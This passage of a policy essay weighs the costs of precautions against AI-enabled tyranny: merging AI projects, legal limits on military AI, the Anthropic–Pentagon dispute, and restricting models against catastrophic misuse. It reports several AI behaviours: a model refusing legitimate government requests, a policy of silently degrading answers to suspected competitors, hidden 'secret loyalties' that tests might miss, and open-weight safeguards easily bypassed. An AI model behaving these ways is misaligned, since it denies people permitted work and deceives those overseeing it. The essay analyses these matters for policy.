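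Keeping several projects could make the alliance between leader and company less dangerous. If a country has only one project, a president who controls it faces no domestic competitor with comparable AI. Forethought also points out that a country has one president with limited attention, so a single project would probably work more closely with the government than any one of several could. Several companies would leave more experts outside the alliance who could discover a secret loyalty and would have reason to expose it.

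But if keeping several AI projects shortens the democracies' lead, an autocracy is more likely to overtake them. Merging the projects would have the opposite effects, provided that it did lengthen the lead.

The essay's summary gives no separate figures for the two routes, so suppose that a successful alliance and an autocracy winning each have a 7 percent chance under a merger, and that keeping several projects halves the first to 3.5 percent. The combined risk then falls unless the chance of an autocracy winning rises by more than half, to above 10.5 percent. If Forethought is right that a merger would barely affect who reaches AGI first, the increase would be much smaller than that, and keeping several projects would make people safer overall. If China were only weeks behind and pooling would add a year to the lead, the increase could easily be larger.

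Halving the alliance risk may be optimistic, because a leader can favour one company with contracts, chips and protection from regulators while the others remain in business. nonplus counts an alliance with a single leading company among the two largest routes, so competition between companies does not seem to do much to prevent it. Cotra doubts that anyone could keep several companies evenly matched, and warns that a closer race leaves each of them less time to make its systems safe. She would prefer to require companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Neither measure would prevent developers from pooling their chips, although the first might let a rival country buy what it would otherwise have to steal or build.

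Forethought suggests a similar compromise. One central project would train the most powerful models and test their safety, but it would have to share models nearly as good with many private companies. This would keep most of the benefit of pooling. But competing companies sell access to their models because they need the revenue, while a central project would provide access only because a rule required it, and whoever controlled the project might be powerful enough to ignore the rule.

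If permanent foreign rule and permanent rule by a domestic tyrant are both realistic, maximin favors neither merging the projects nor keeping them separate. A supporter of several projects then has to compare probabilities, and argue that a merger would raise the chance of domestic tyranny more than it would lower the chance of foreign domination. That position is reasonable because a merger's effect on the lead is uncertain.

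## Security given up by limiting military uses of AI

A country's lead in AI is worth little in a war if its armed forces are not allowed to use it. As a precaution against entrenchment, a country could forbid its forces from using AI against its own citizens, or keep AI from replacing soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order. Americans faced a similar choice in 1787, when many feared that a permanent army would eventually make someone a tyrant.

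### Standing armies and the American Constitution

An opponent of the proposed Constitution, writing as "Brutus", cited Julius Caesar and Oliver Cromwell, who had both turned armies on the governments that raised them. Brutus wanted to ban peacetime troops, except guards for arsenals and frontier posts, and to require a two-thirds vote in Congress to raise more. At the Constitutional Convention, Elbridge Gerry proposed a peacetime limit of two or three thousand men.

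Alexander Hamilton replied in *Federalist* No. 25 that a country under such a ban would have to wait for an invasion before it could prepare to resist one. James Madison argued in No. 41 that no country can safely forbid its own readiness for war unless it can also forbid every enemy's. Madison also took the fear of tyranny seriously, writing that the Romans had lost their liberty through their military triumphs and that a standing force was dangerous even where it was necessary. Both men objected that disarmament could itself end in disaster, so it could not guarantee an acceptable minimum.

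The Constitution lets Congress raise an army of any size but forbids it to appropriate money for it for more than two years at a time. Hamilton explained in Federalist No. 26 that Congress would therefore have to debate the army and vote on it openly at least once every two years. He argued that plots against the liberty of a large country take time, so a plotter would have to win several such votes, with House elections in between.

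This was a partial precaution, since Congress could still decide the army's size and weapons but had to renew its consent for the army to continue. In 1791 a confederation of Native American nations killed more than 600 American soldiers near the Wabash River, and Congress responded by authorising a force of about 5,000. Gerry's limit would have prohibited a force that large in peacetime. The United States now has the world's most expensive armed forces under the same two-year rule, so the rule has evidently sacrificed very little security. It is harder to tell how much protection the rule has provided, since several democracies without one have also never had a military coup.

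The founders also relied on armies being made up of people. Madison calculated in Federalist No. 46 that a country could keep at most one in a hundred of its inhabitants under arms. For the United States, that meant 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers, facing a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens. Weapons that need no soldiers would remove this limit, and the two-year rule on army funding might not cover them. In 1904 the US solicitor general interpreted the rule as applying only to the support of troops, not to their equipment. In 1948 the attorney general relied on that opinion to let the Air Force request aircraft money with no time limit. On this interpretation, Congress could fund an army of machines indefinitely with a single vote.

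### What coup-proofing costs in battle

Many rulers have weakened their own armies to stay in power, and political scientists have studied how much worse those armies fight. James Quinlivan's article *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves. They gave the most sensitive posts to relatives and members of trusted groups, set up a second armed force alongside the regular one, and had several security agencies watch the officers and one another. They also paid their forces well. The second force only had to hold off rebels around the capital until loyal units arrived, so it did not need to be able to defeat the whole army.

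In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge examines how a ruler's precautions against coups can weaken an army in battle. She compares North with South Vietnam, and Iran with Iraq during their war in the 1980s, looking at how each army promoted officers, trained, organised its command and shared information. A ruler who fears a coup tends to promote loyal officers over competent ones, restrict large exercises, insist on personally approving troop movements and discourage officers from talking to one another. Talmadge then assesses how well units performed in combat, from basic skills such as using cover to complex operations that combine infantry, tanks and artillery.

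South Vietnam's army mostly fought badly, but its 1st Division, which had better commanders and training, did much better with similar equipment. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein relaxed these practices in part of the army after Iran captured the al-Faw peninsula in 1986. Those units trained seriously under commanders who had more freedom, and they retook al-Faw in less than two days in April 1988. Iran was exhausted by then and Iraq was using chemical weapons, so better organisation does not explain the whole victory. The South Vietnamese comparison is more convincing because the units being compared belonged to the same army and fought the same enemy.

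Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt looked for the same effect statistically in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (2011). To measure how far each state had divided its ground forces among rival organisations, they squared each organisation's share of the troops, added the squares and divided 1 by the total. A state with 90 percent of its troops in the army and 10 percent in a presidential guard scores about 1.2, while a state that splits them equally scores 2. The more a state had divided its forces compared with its opponent, the worse it did in battle, judged by the losses it inflicted and suffered.

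This is a correlation, and the causation may partly run the other way. Rulers divide an army when they already distrust its officers, and an army full of plotters may fight badly however its ruler organises it. Still, the studies agree that some coup-proofing makes armies fight worse. The worst practices seem to be those Talmadge describes, because they leave an army with poor commanders who cannot coordinate. Good pay costs only money, and a small guard near the capital takes few troops from the front.

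### Why legal limits may cost less

Coup-proofing is meant to keep a dictator safe from the army, whereas legal limits on military AI are supposed to protect citizens from whoever commands the army. A democracy can forbid the use of armed drones against protesters without promoting incompetent generals or cancelling exercises. Pilster and Böhmelt found in a separate 2012 study that democracies do less coup-proofing than autocracies, so the evidence on its drawbacks comes largely from governments unlike those that would adopt legal limits.

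Armies fight worse when distant superiors must approve their decisions, and this finding probably does carry over to AI. A rule that required a minister's permission for every AI-guided strike would cause the same delays as Saddam's early command system. Rules that keep people in the chain of command should therefore leave the decision with someone close to the fighting.

In Ukraine, Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A badly designed rule could ban the autonomous navigation that lets a drone reach its target without that link. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimates that drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for those under manual control. An army that gave up this accuracy while its enemy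 did not could lose a war. But a person can choose the target before the drone flies the last stretch alone, so a rule that requires a human decision to attack could keep much of the benefit.

A rule like this gives up more security as fighting speeds up. If an enemy's AI systems can find and attack targets faster than a person can read a screen, a country that requires a human decision for every shot may lose. It could instead require human consent for each mission as a whole. Suppose it has 10,000 armed drones and needs one officer to release each group of 100. If each officer has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing an order to attack citizens, the chance that all 100 obey is about 0.6 percent. With only ten officers, it would be about 60 percent. These figures overstate the protection, because a plotter would choose obedient officers and might not need all the drones. They still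 suggest that a country could replace most of its soldiers and keep enough people to make a coup risky.

Dictators may gain more from military AI than democracies do. AI forces loyal to one leader would not need coup-proofing, so a dictator could have an army that was both obedient and effective. Democracies would then lose a long-held advantage, and strict limits on their own forces would become riskier.

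### The two uses that Anthropic refused

In 2026, the security given up by limiting military AI became a practical dispute between the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the agencies to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

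In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. A contract limited only by the law might therefore permit mass surveillance.

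On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March.

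### What the Pentagon thought it would lose

Mass surveillance of Americans adds little to the country's defence against foreign armies, though it might help the police. Autonomous weapons could matter much more to defence, but NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the limits removed a future option but did not prevent any planned operation.

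The Pentagon's main complaint was about Anthropic's control over Claude. Its under secretary, Emil Michael, feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its limits. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

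Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to either limit. This is the most persuasive part of the Pentagon's case, because a commander who had to call a company during a battle would face the kind of delay that weakened coup-proofed armies. However, the commander would have had to call only about mass surveillance or autonomous killing, and the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any wider role in military decisions.

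Claude had also refused some legitimate requests. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the court, built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. One such incident, in 2025, involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Such failures are a real drawback of cautious AI models, but they came from general safeguards, and dropping the two contractual limits would not have prevented them.

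Anthropic said that it could not shut down or change a model after delivery, or see how the Pentagon was using it. It could enforce its limits only through a contract. By the summer, the government had stopped defending its claim that the company could interfere during an operation, and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. The company replied that the Pentagon tests every version and decides when to install it.

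Testing does not fully answer this worry, because tests might miss a hidden change, such as a secret loyalty. But any AI company could make such a change. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes government lawyers calling AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware. That problem applies to every supplier's models, including those of companies that accept all lawful uses, and it is a good reason not to let such models kill without human approval.

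In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) presents the Pentagon's position without the accusation of sabotage. He argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for commanders simply by reserving control over lawful uses of technology they depend on. This is a fair point about any limit whose meaning is disputed. Officers might avoid using Claude for a permitted task, such as selecting targets for a human to approve, because they were unsure where autonomous warfare began. Clearer definitions could have reduced this loss, and the two sides were still exchanging draft wording on 4 March.

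### How easily the Pentagon could go elsewhere

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the announcements against Anthropic, according to ABC News. Cotra observes that the leading American developers have stayed within a few months of one another, which also suggests that a replacement would not have been far behind Anthropic.

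The government's conduct makes Claude look harder to replace. Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" and considered forcing Anthropic to supply it. He required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months during the changeover. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using the model.

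The evidence therefore points to a temporary loss of quality and the trouble of switching, but no lasting gap in the country's defences. No published study compares how well military units worked before and after they gave up Claude, so the size of even this loss is unknown.

Because one company is easily replaced, its refusal alone also provides little protection. If OpenAI supplies what Anthropic will not, both the military and a future tyrant lose almost nothing. According to a news report cited in the case, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. The protection would be much stronger if all the leading developers refused the same uses. But the armed forces would then have to do without those uses or build their own models, and Anthropic's case does not show how large that loss would be.

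### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled against the government, setting aside the designation and blocking the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The law in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a sensitive system. Lin held that this covers only covert acts, not open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

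The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law requires no bad motive. As Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports, the majority took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause an important operation to fail. It also rejected the claim of retaliation, holding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term.

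Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two judgments conflict on the motive, but the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. Neither court measured what the military lost because of the limits. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic was a saboteur and found none, while the appeals majority left it to the president and the secretary to weigh the risks.

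Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the label under the 2018 law remains in force.

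### The cost of punishing the supplier

Most of the disruption came from the government's response to the limits. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude and ended the relationship through ordinary procurement, as the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog Notice & Comment points out. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the handover. The Pentagon would then only have had to switch systems and give up whatever advantage Claude had over its replacement.

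Trump's order instead reached agencies that had no role in either disputed use. The departments of State, the Treasury and Veterans Affairs cut off access to Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work involving Claude. One business partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members faced cancelled contracts and had to redesign products. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stood.

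Little of this should count toward what precaution gives up, because the losses came mostly from the reaction to the two limits rather than from the limits themselves. A health agency that lost a useful tool, for example, did not lose it because Claude was unavailable for autonomous warfare.

The appeals majority defended the wider exclusion on the ground that contractors had built Claude into their own products and examining every use would have taken time and money, so the secretary chose to exclude it altogether. That reasoning applies to contractors' work on the Pentagon's systems, but not to the Treasury or to a contractor's private business with Anthropic, which the government conceded Hegseth had no legal authority to ban. Even within the Pentagon's systems, exclusion causes problems of its own. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling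 Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

Punishing companies for limiting military uses also makes those limits less likely to survive. A company that has seen Anthropic lose contracts may accept "all lawful uses" even if its engineers think its model is unsafe for some of them. The people who would gain most from removing a safeguard would then decide whether to keep it.

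Hegseth's objection that a private company should not have a veto over the armed forces is still serious, and Congress could meet it by writing the two limits into law. Every supplier would then face the same rule, and a contract for all lawful uses would exclude mass surveillance and fully autonomous killing. Banning the surveillance would give up little security. Banning the autonomous weapons could give up much more if a rival's weapons began to win battles because they did not wait for human approval. Congress could require itself to renew the weapons ban every two years, as the 1787 Constitution does for army funding, although a frightened legislature might then let the ban lapse just when a would-be tyrant wanted it gone.

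## Protection against catastrophic misuse given up by spreading AI

People need protection from small groups as well as from foreign armies. If AI lets a handful of people do damage that once took an army, each wider release of a strong model adds possible attackers. A precaution that spreads AI could then lower the guaranteed minimum, as defeat in war would. How much protection people give up depends on whether concentrating AI would keep dangerous abilities away from such groups, and for how long.

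### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and Bostrom considers this a matter of luck.

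Applied to misuse by small groups, the hypothesis comes down to four claims:

1. If technology keeps developing, some invention will let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction.
2. Some of the people who can use it will do so, even at great cost to themselves.
3. States today cannot reliably stop them.
4. Devastation is therefore almost certain unless states acquire far stronger preventive policing and global governance.

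Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed less than 7.5 percent of the world's population. Preventive policing is the ability to intercept almost anyone who starts to prepare a gravely illegal act. Global governance is a reliable way to make states cooperate even when their vital security interests conflict. Today's world has little of either, and people have a wide variety of motives. Bostrom calls this combination the "semi-anarchic default condition". He calls people who would destroy civilisation whatever the consequences for themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

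A sufficiently destructive weapon can threaten civilisation without being trivially easy to make. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. But if the same five people could make a germ that kills billions from a single release, he would expect civilisation to last only a few years. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so the motive already exists. Bostrom's rough guess is that halving the number of people with this motive might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because one of those who remain could be enough.

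The policing he has in mind would be extreme. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings in real time, and officers investigate anything suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. States might have to build it before the dangerous invention appeared, because they could have only days or hours of warning.

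Bostrom warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that political progress might end permanently if a harmful ideology captured a world government. He calls surveillance that a state builds in advance but leaves unused "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone can switch it on. He also thinks a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. He does not decide whether the protection would be worth the danger. The consent requirement works only while those parties stay independent, and a ruler who wanted permanent power would probably target them first.

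He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

### The argument applied to AI

AI could be the invention that makes other weapons easy. On this view, protection from misuse requires concentrating it:

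1. Stronger AI makes weapons of mass destruction cheaper to design and easier to use.
2. Defences cannot stop every such weapon.
3. Somebody must therefore deny most people the strongest AI.
4. As AI gets cheaper, only an authority with a near-monopoly on the strongest systems can enforce this.
5. Therefore, one authority, or very few, should control those systems.

The cost of hacking with AI has fallen. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compares Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model of similar skill released five months later. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

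A cheap hacking tool is still not a weapon of mass destruction. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and no cyberattack has come close to the scale of devastation Bostrom defines.

Biological misuse could reach that scale, but the evidence is less direct. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The model was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. These tests show that the safeguards are weak, but they are far from showing that five people could now start a pandemic,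 because someone with good answers still has to grow a pathogen and spread it.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, but did not release it to the public. It gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* lists Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Quartz (2026).

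Within about two months, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

The figure of 10,000 includes flaws that have been found but not fixed. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and patching them, although many partners were also using the model to write patches. Publishing a patch can also help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which an open-weight model worked backwards from published fixes to build attacks before users had received the update. A head start in finding flaws therefore protects people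 only if the fixes reach their machines quickly.

Anthropic was soon not the only company with such a model. That same April, AISI measured some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques usually get round its safeguards but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in making a competitor look careless, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

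Defenders of important software thus got a head start of four or five months without anyone having a monopoly. Anthropic held back its own model while still facing competition from other companies. A single American project might also have held back GPT-5.5, but it would have had no power over Z.ai.

### Private control over access

Project Glasswing also left one company, Anthropic, to decide whose software was important enough to protect first. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced cyber tools. By June about 200 had Mythos Preview, and everyone else depended on Anthropic's judgement. People worried about a coup also had to rely on that judgement, since a model that can find flaws in a bank's software might find them in a rival's or a government's.

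*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, an essay from the summer of 2026, accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons but objects to a handful of companies deciding who may work on frontier AI. It cites an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when users seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. The essay argues that "good intentions are not a governance system" and that the deeper problem was the company's assumption that the decision belonged to it.

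The complaint about accountability is fair. The essay is less convincing when it argues that safety comes from error correction, in which many independent people find and fix mistakes. This works for aircraft because engineers learn from each crash, but it works badly for a released pathogen, which might leave nobody able to learn from it. However, the essay does not ask for openness at all costs, and it proposes a research commons with enough computing power and money for outside scientists to work at the frontier. Such a body could study dangerous models without publishing them.

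Different users can have different levels of access. In November Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. A public body could set the rules for such applications, which would answer much of the complaint about private gatekeepers. Allowing appeals against refusals would give up hardly any protection.

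### How long restriction lasts

The lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough measure of how long restriction delays the spread of a capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates the time from when a public closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability to when the open-weight model became available. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects similar estimates. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on hacking.

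| | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

The estimates use different tests, so the table does not show a trend. AISI did find a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. Barry's figure also suggests that GLM-5.3 may not fully match Mythos Preview, since nobody outside Anthropic had that model six or seven months before August. The two findings can both be true if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work, but less well.

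Raschka points out that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models. If a developer keeps a model to itself, outsiders take longer to match it than these public comparisons suggest. Holding a model back might also slow competitors who would have trained on its answers. Both points favour restriction, but they apply to any developer that holds back its models, whether or not it has a monopoly.

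Restricting only American models would have done little to prevent misuse, because even if the United States had banned open-weight releases, an attacker would still have had Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot published on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was weaker than Kimi and 175 days behind the public frontier when Amazon released its weights on 1 December.

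Four to seven months is long enough to patch a browser, but probably too short to replace the old software in thousands of hospitals and water plants, and much too short for many defences against disease. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, even though governments put enormous resources into them. A restriction that lasts only as long as the present lag therefore protects people mainly against dangers they can defend against quickly.

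### Removing dangerous material from training

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous without restricting who could have it. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the company removed cybersecurity material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks, hoping to weaken the model's ability to find and exploit flaws while keeping its general coding skill. The model scored 81 percent on the company's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without these measures.

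Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points. Moonshot prevented about a sixth of that increase, so attackers still got a far better tool than before.

The result is not surprising, because most of what someone needs to know to break software is how it works. Removing dangerous knowledge may be more promising in biology. A model can be excellent at programming or tax advice without being trained on anything about dangerous pathogens, so a developer could remove that material with less harm to the model's other abilities. But someone with the weights and the missing papers could train the model on them, and legitimate researchers would also lose some help.

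Such measures also depend on every developer's restraint. Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights to complete safety work. Anthropic still found the released model's safeguards very easy to bypass. Such a mistake is permanent because, as AISI notes, once weights are public, developers can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and people can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

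### Stronger defences

If dangerous abilities will spread anyway, one alternative is to make attacks less harmful. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for speeding up technologies that favour defence and need no central controller, such as secure software and cleaner indoor air. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recommends in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that societies prepare for an ability between its first appearance and its wide spread. AISI also describes this lag as preparation time.

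In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that keeping AI in few hands creates single points of failure. They would place most defences where attacks happen. An email filter, for example, catches fraudulent emails whoever or whatever wrote them, while a safeguard in one model does nothing about emails from another.

Cotra compares defenders who need AI to police who need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers need AI to find flaws as fast as attackers do, and auditors may need it to spot fraud that AI has made subtler and more frequent. This is an argument for giving defenders wide access to strong models. It is also an argument against concentration, because if one company's AI surpassed all others, people might have only that AI to protect them from it. An employee who misused it, or a thief who stole it, would then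 face no comparable defence.

This alternative is good for software. Defenders can check their own code with the same model that attackers use, often before publishing the code, and one patch can protect millions of computers. The organisations at greatest risk are those without enough staff to apply patches quickly, and concentrating AI would not give them more.

### When attack is easier than defence

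People cannot be immunised against a new pathogen as quickly as software can be patched. An attacker would need only one pathogen that works, while defenders would have to prepare for every pathogen that AI might help someone design, and protect billions of people in places that differ greatly in wealth and competence. If attackers have this large an advantage in biology, spreading the ability to design pathogens could be disastrous however much governments spent on vaccines.

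A government can still make biological attack harder without controlling all AI. Bostrom suggests leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers, checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, and promoting protective work such as outbreak monitoring and air filtration. An attacker with a perfect weapon design is much less dangerous without a way to make the weapon. These measures concentrate control over a few laboratory services, which gives a would-be tyrant far less power than control over the strongest AI would.

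Controls on laboratory supplies and equipment may not work for long. AI could suggest methods that avoid the monitored supplies, or make equipment so cheap that inspectors would have to search private garages. Monitoring laboratories might then be more intrusive than restricting the AI models that help the people working in them. Bostrom himself says that such partial measures cover only some dangers and might be temporary.

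Publishing a dangerous model cannot be undone, but a developer that withholds one can still publish it later. This is a good reason to withhold models with serious biological abilities until defences are ready, even if their spread later turns out to be harmless. Several closed developers can each withhold a model, so having more than one developer gives up much less protection than publishing weights does.

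### Whether enforcement requires a monopoly

A careful developer cannot stop another from being careless. Bostrom notes that when people can each take a step independently, the chance that at least one of them will take it approaches certainty as their number grows. Suppose each developer has an independent 5 percent chance in a given year of publishing a disastrously dangerous model. The chance that at least one does so that year is 5 percent with one developer, about 14 percent with three, and about 64 percent with twenty. Moving from one developer to three gives up real protection, but far less than moving from three to twenty.

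A government could reduce the 5 percent for everyone by testing models before release and forbidding developers to publish those that fail. To enforce this, it must be stronger than the people who break the rule, but it doesn't need to be stronger than all law-abiding developers combined. A police force that can use the best models of three companies is no weaker against terrorists than one that relies on a single national project, and it might notice more if the three models miss different things.

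Nuclear weapons are an encouraging precedent. Only nine states have them, and no terrorist group is known to have had one. Rival powers limited the spread of these weapons without any one of them holding a monopoly. Bostrom gives some of the credit to treaties and nonproliferation efforts. However, bomb material is hard to make and heavy to move, while anyone who has a model's weights can copy them within hours.

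Falling costs make the case for a monopoly harder to dismiss. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. If that continues, an authority trying to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for decades would have to stop people everywhere from training and sharing ever smaller models. Eventually it would have to inspect home computers, which is close to Bostrom's panopticon. It would also have to overrule any state that refused to cooperate, and a state with its own frontier developers might resist by force.

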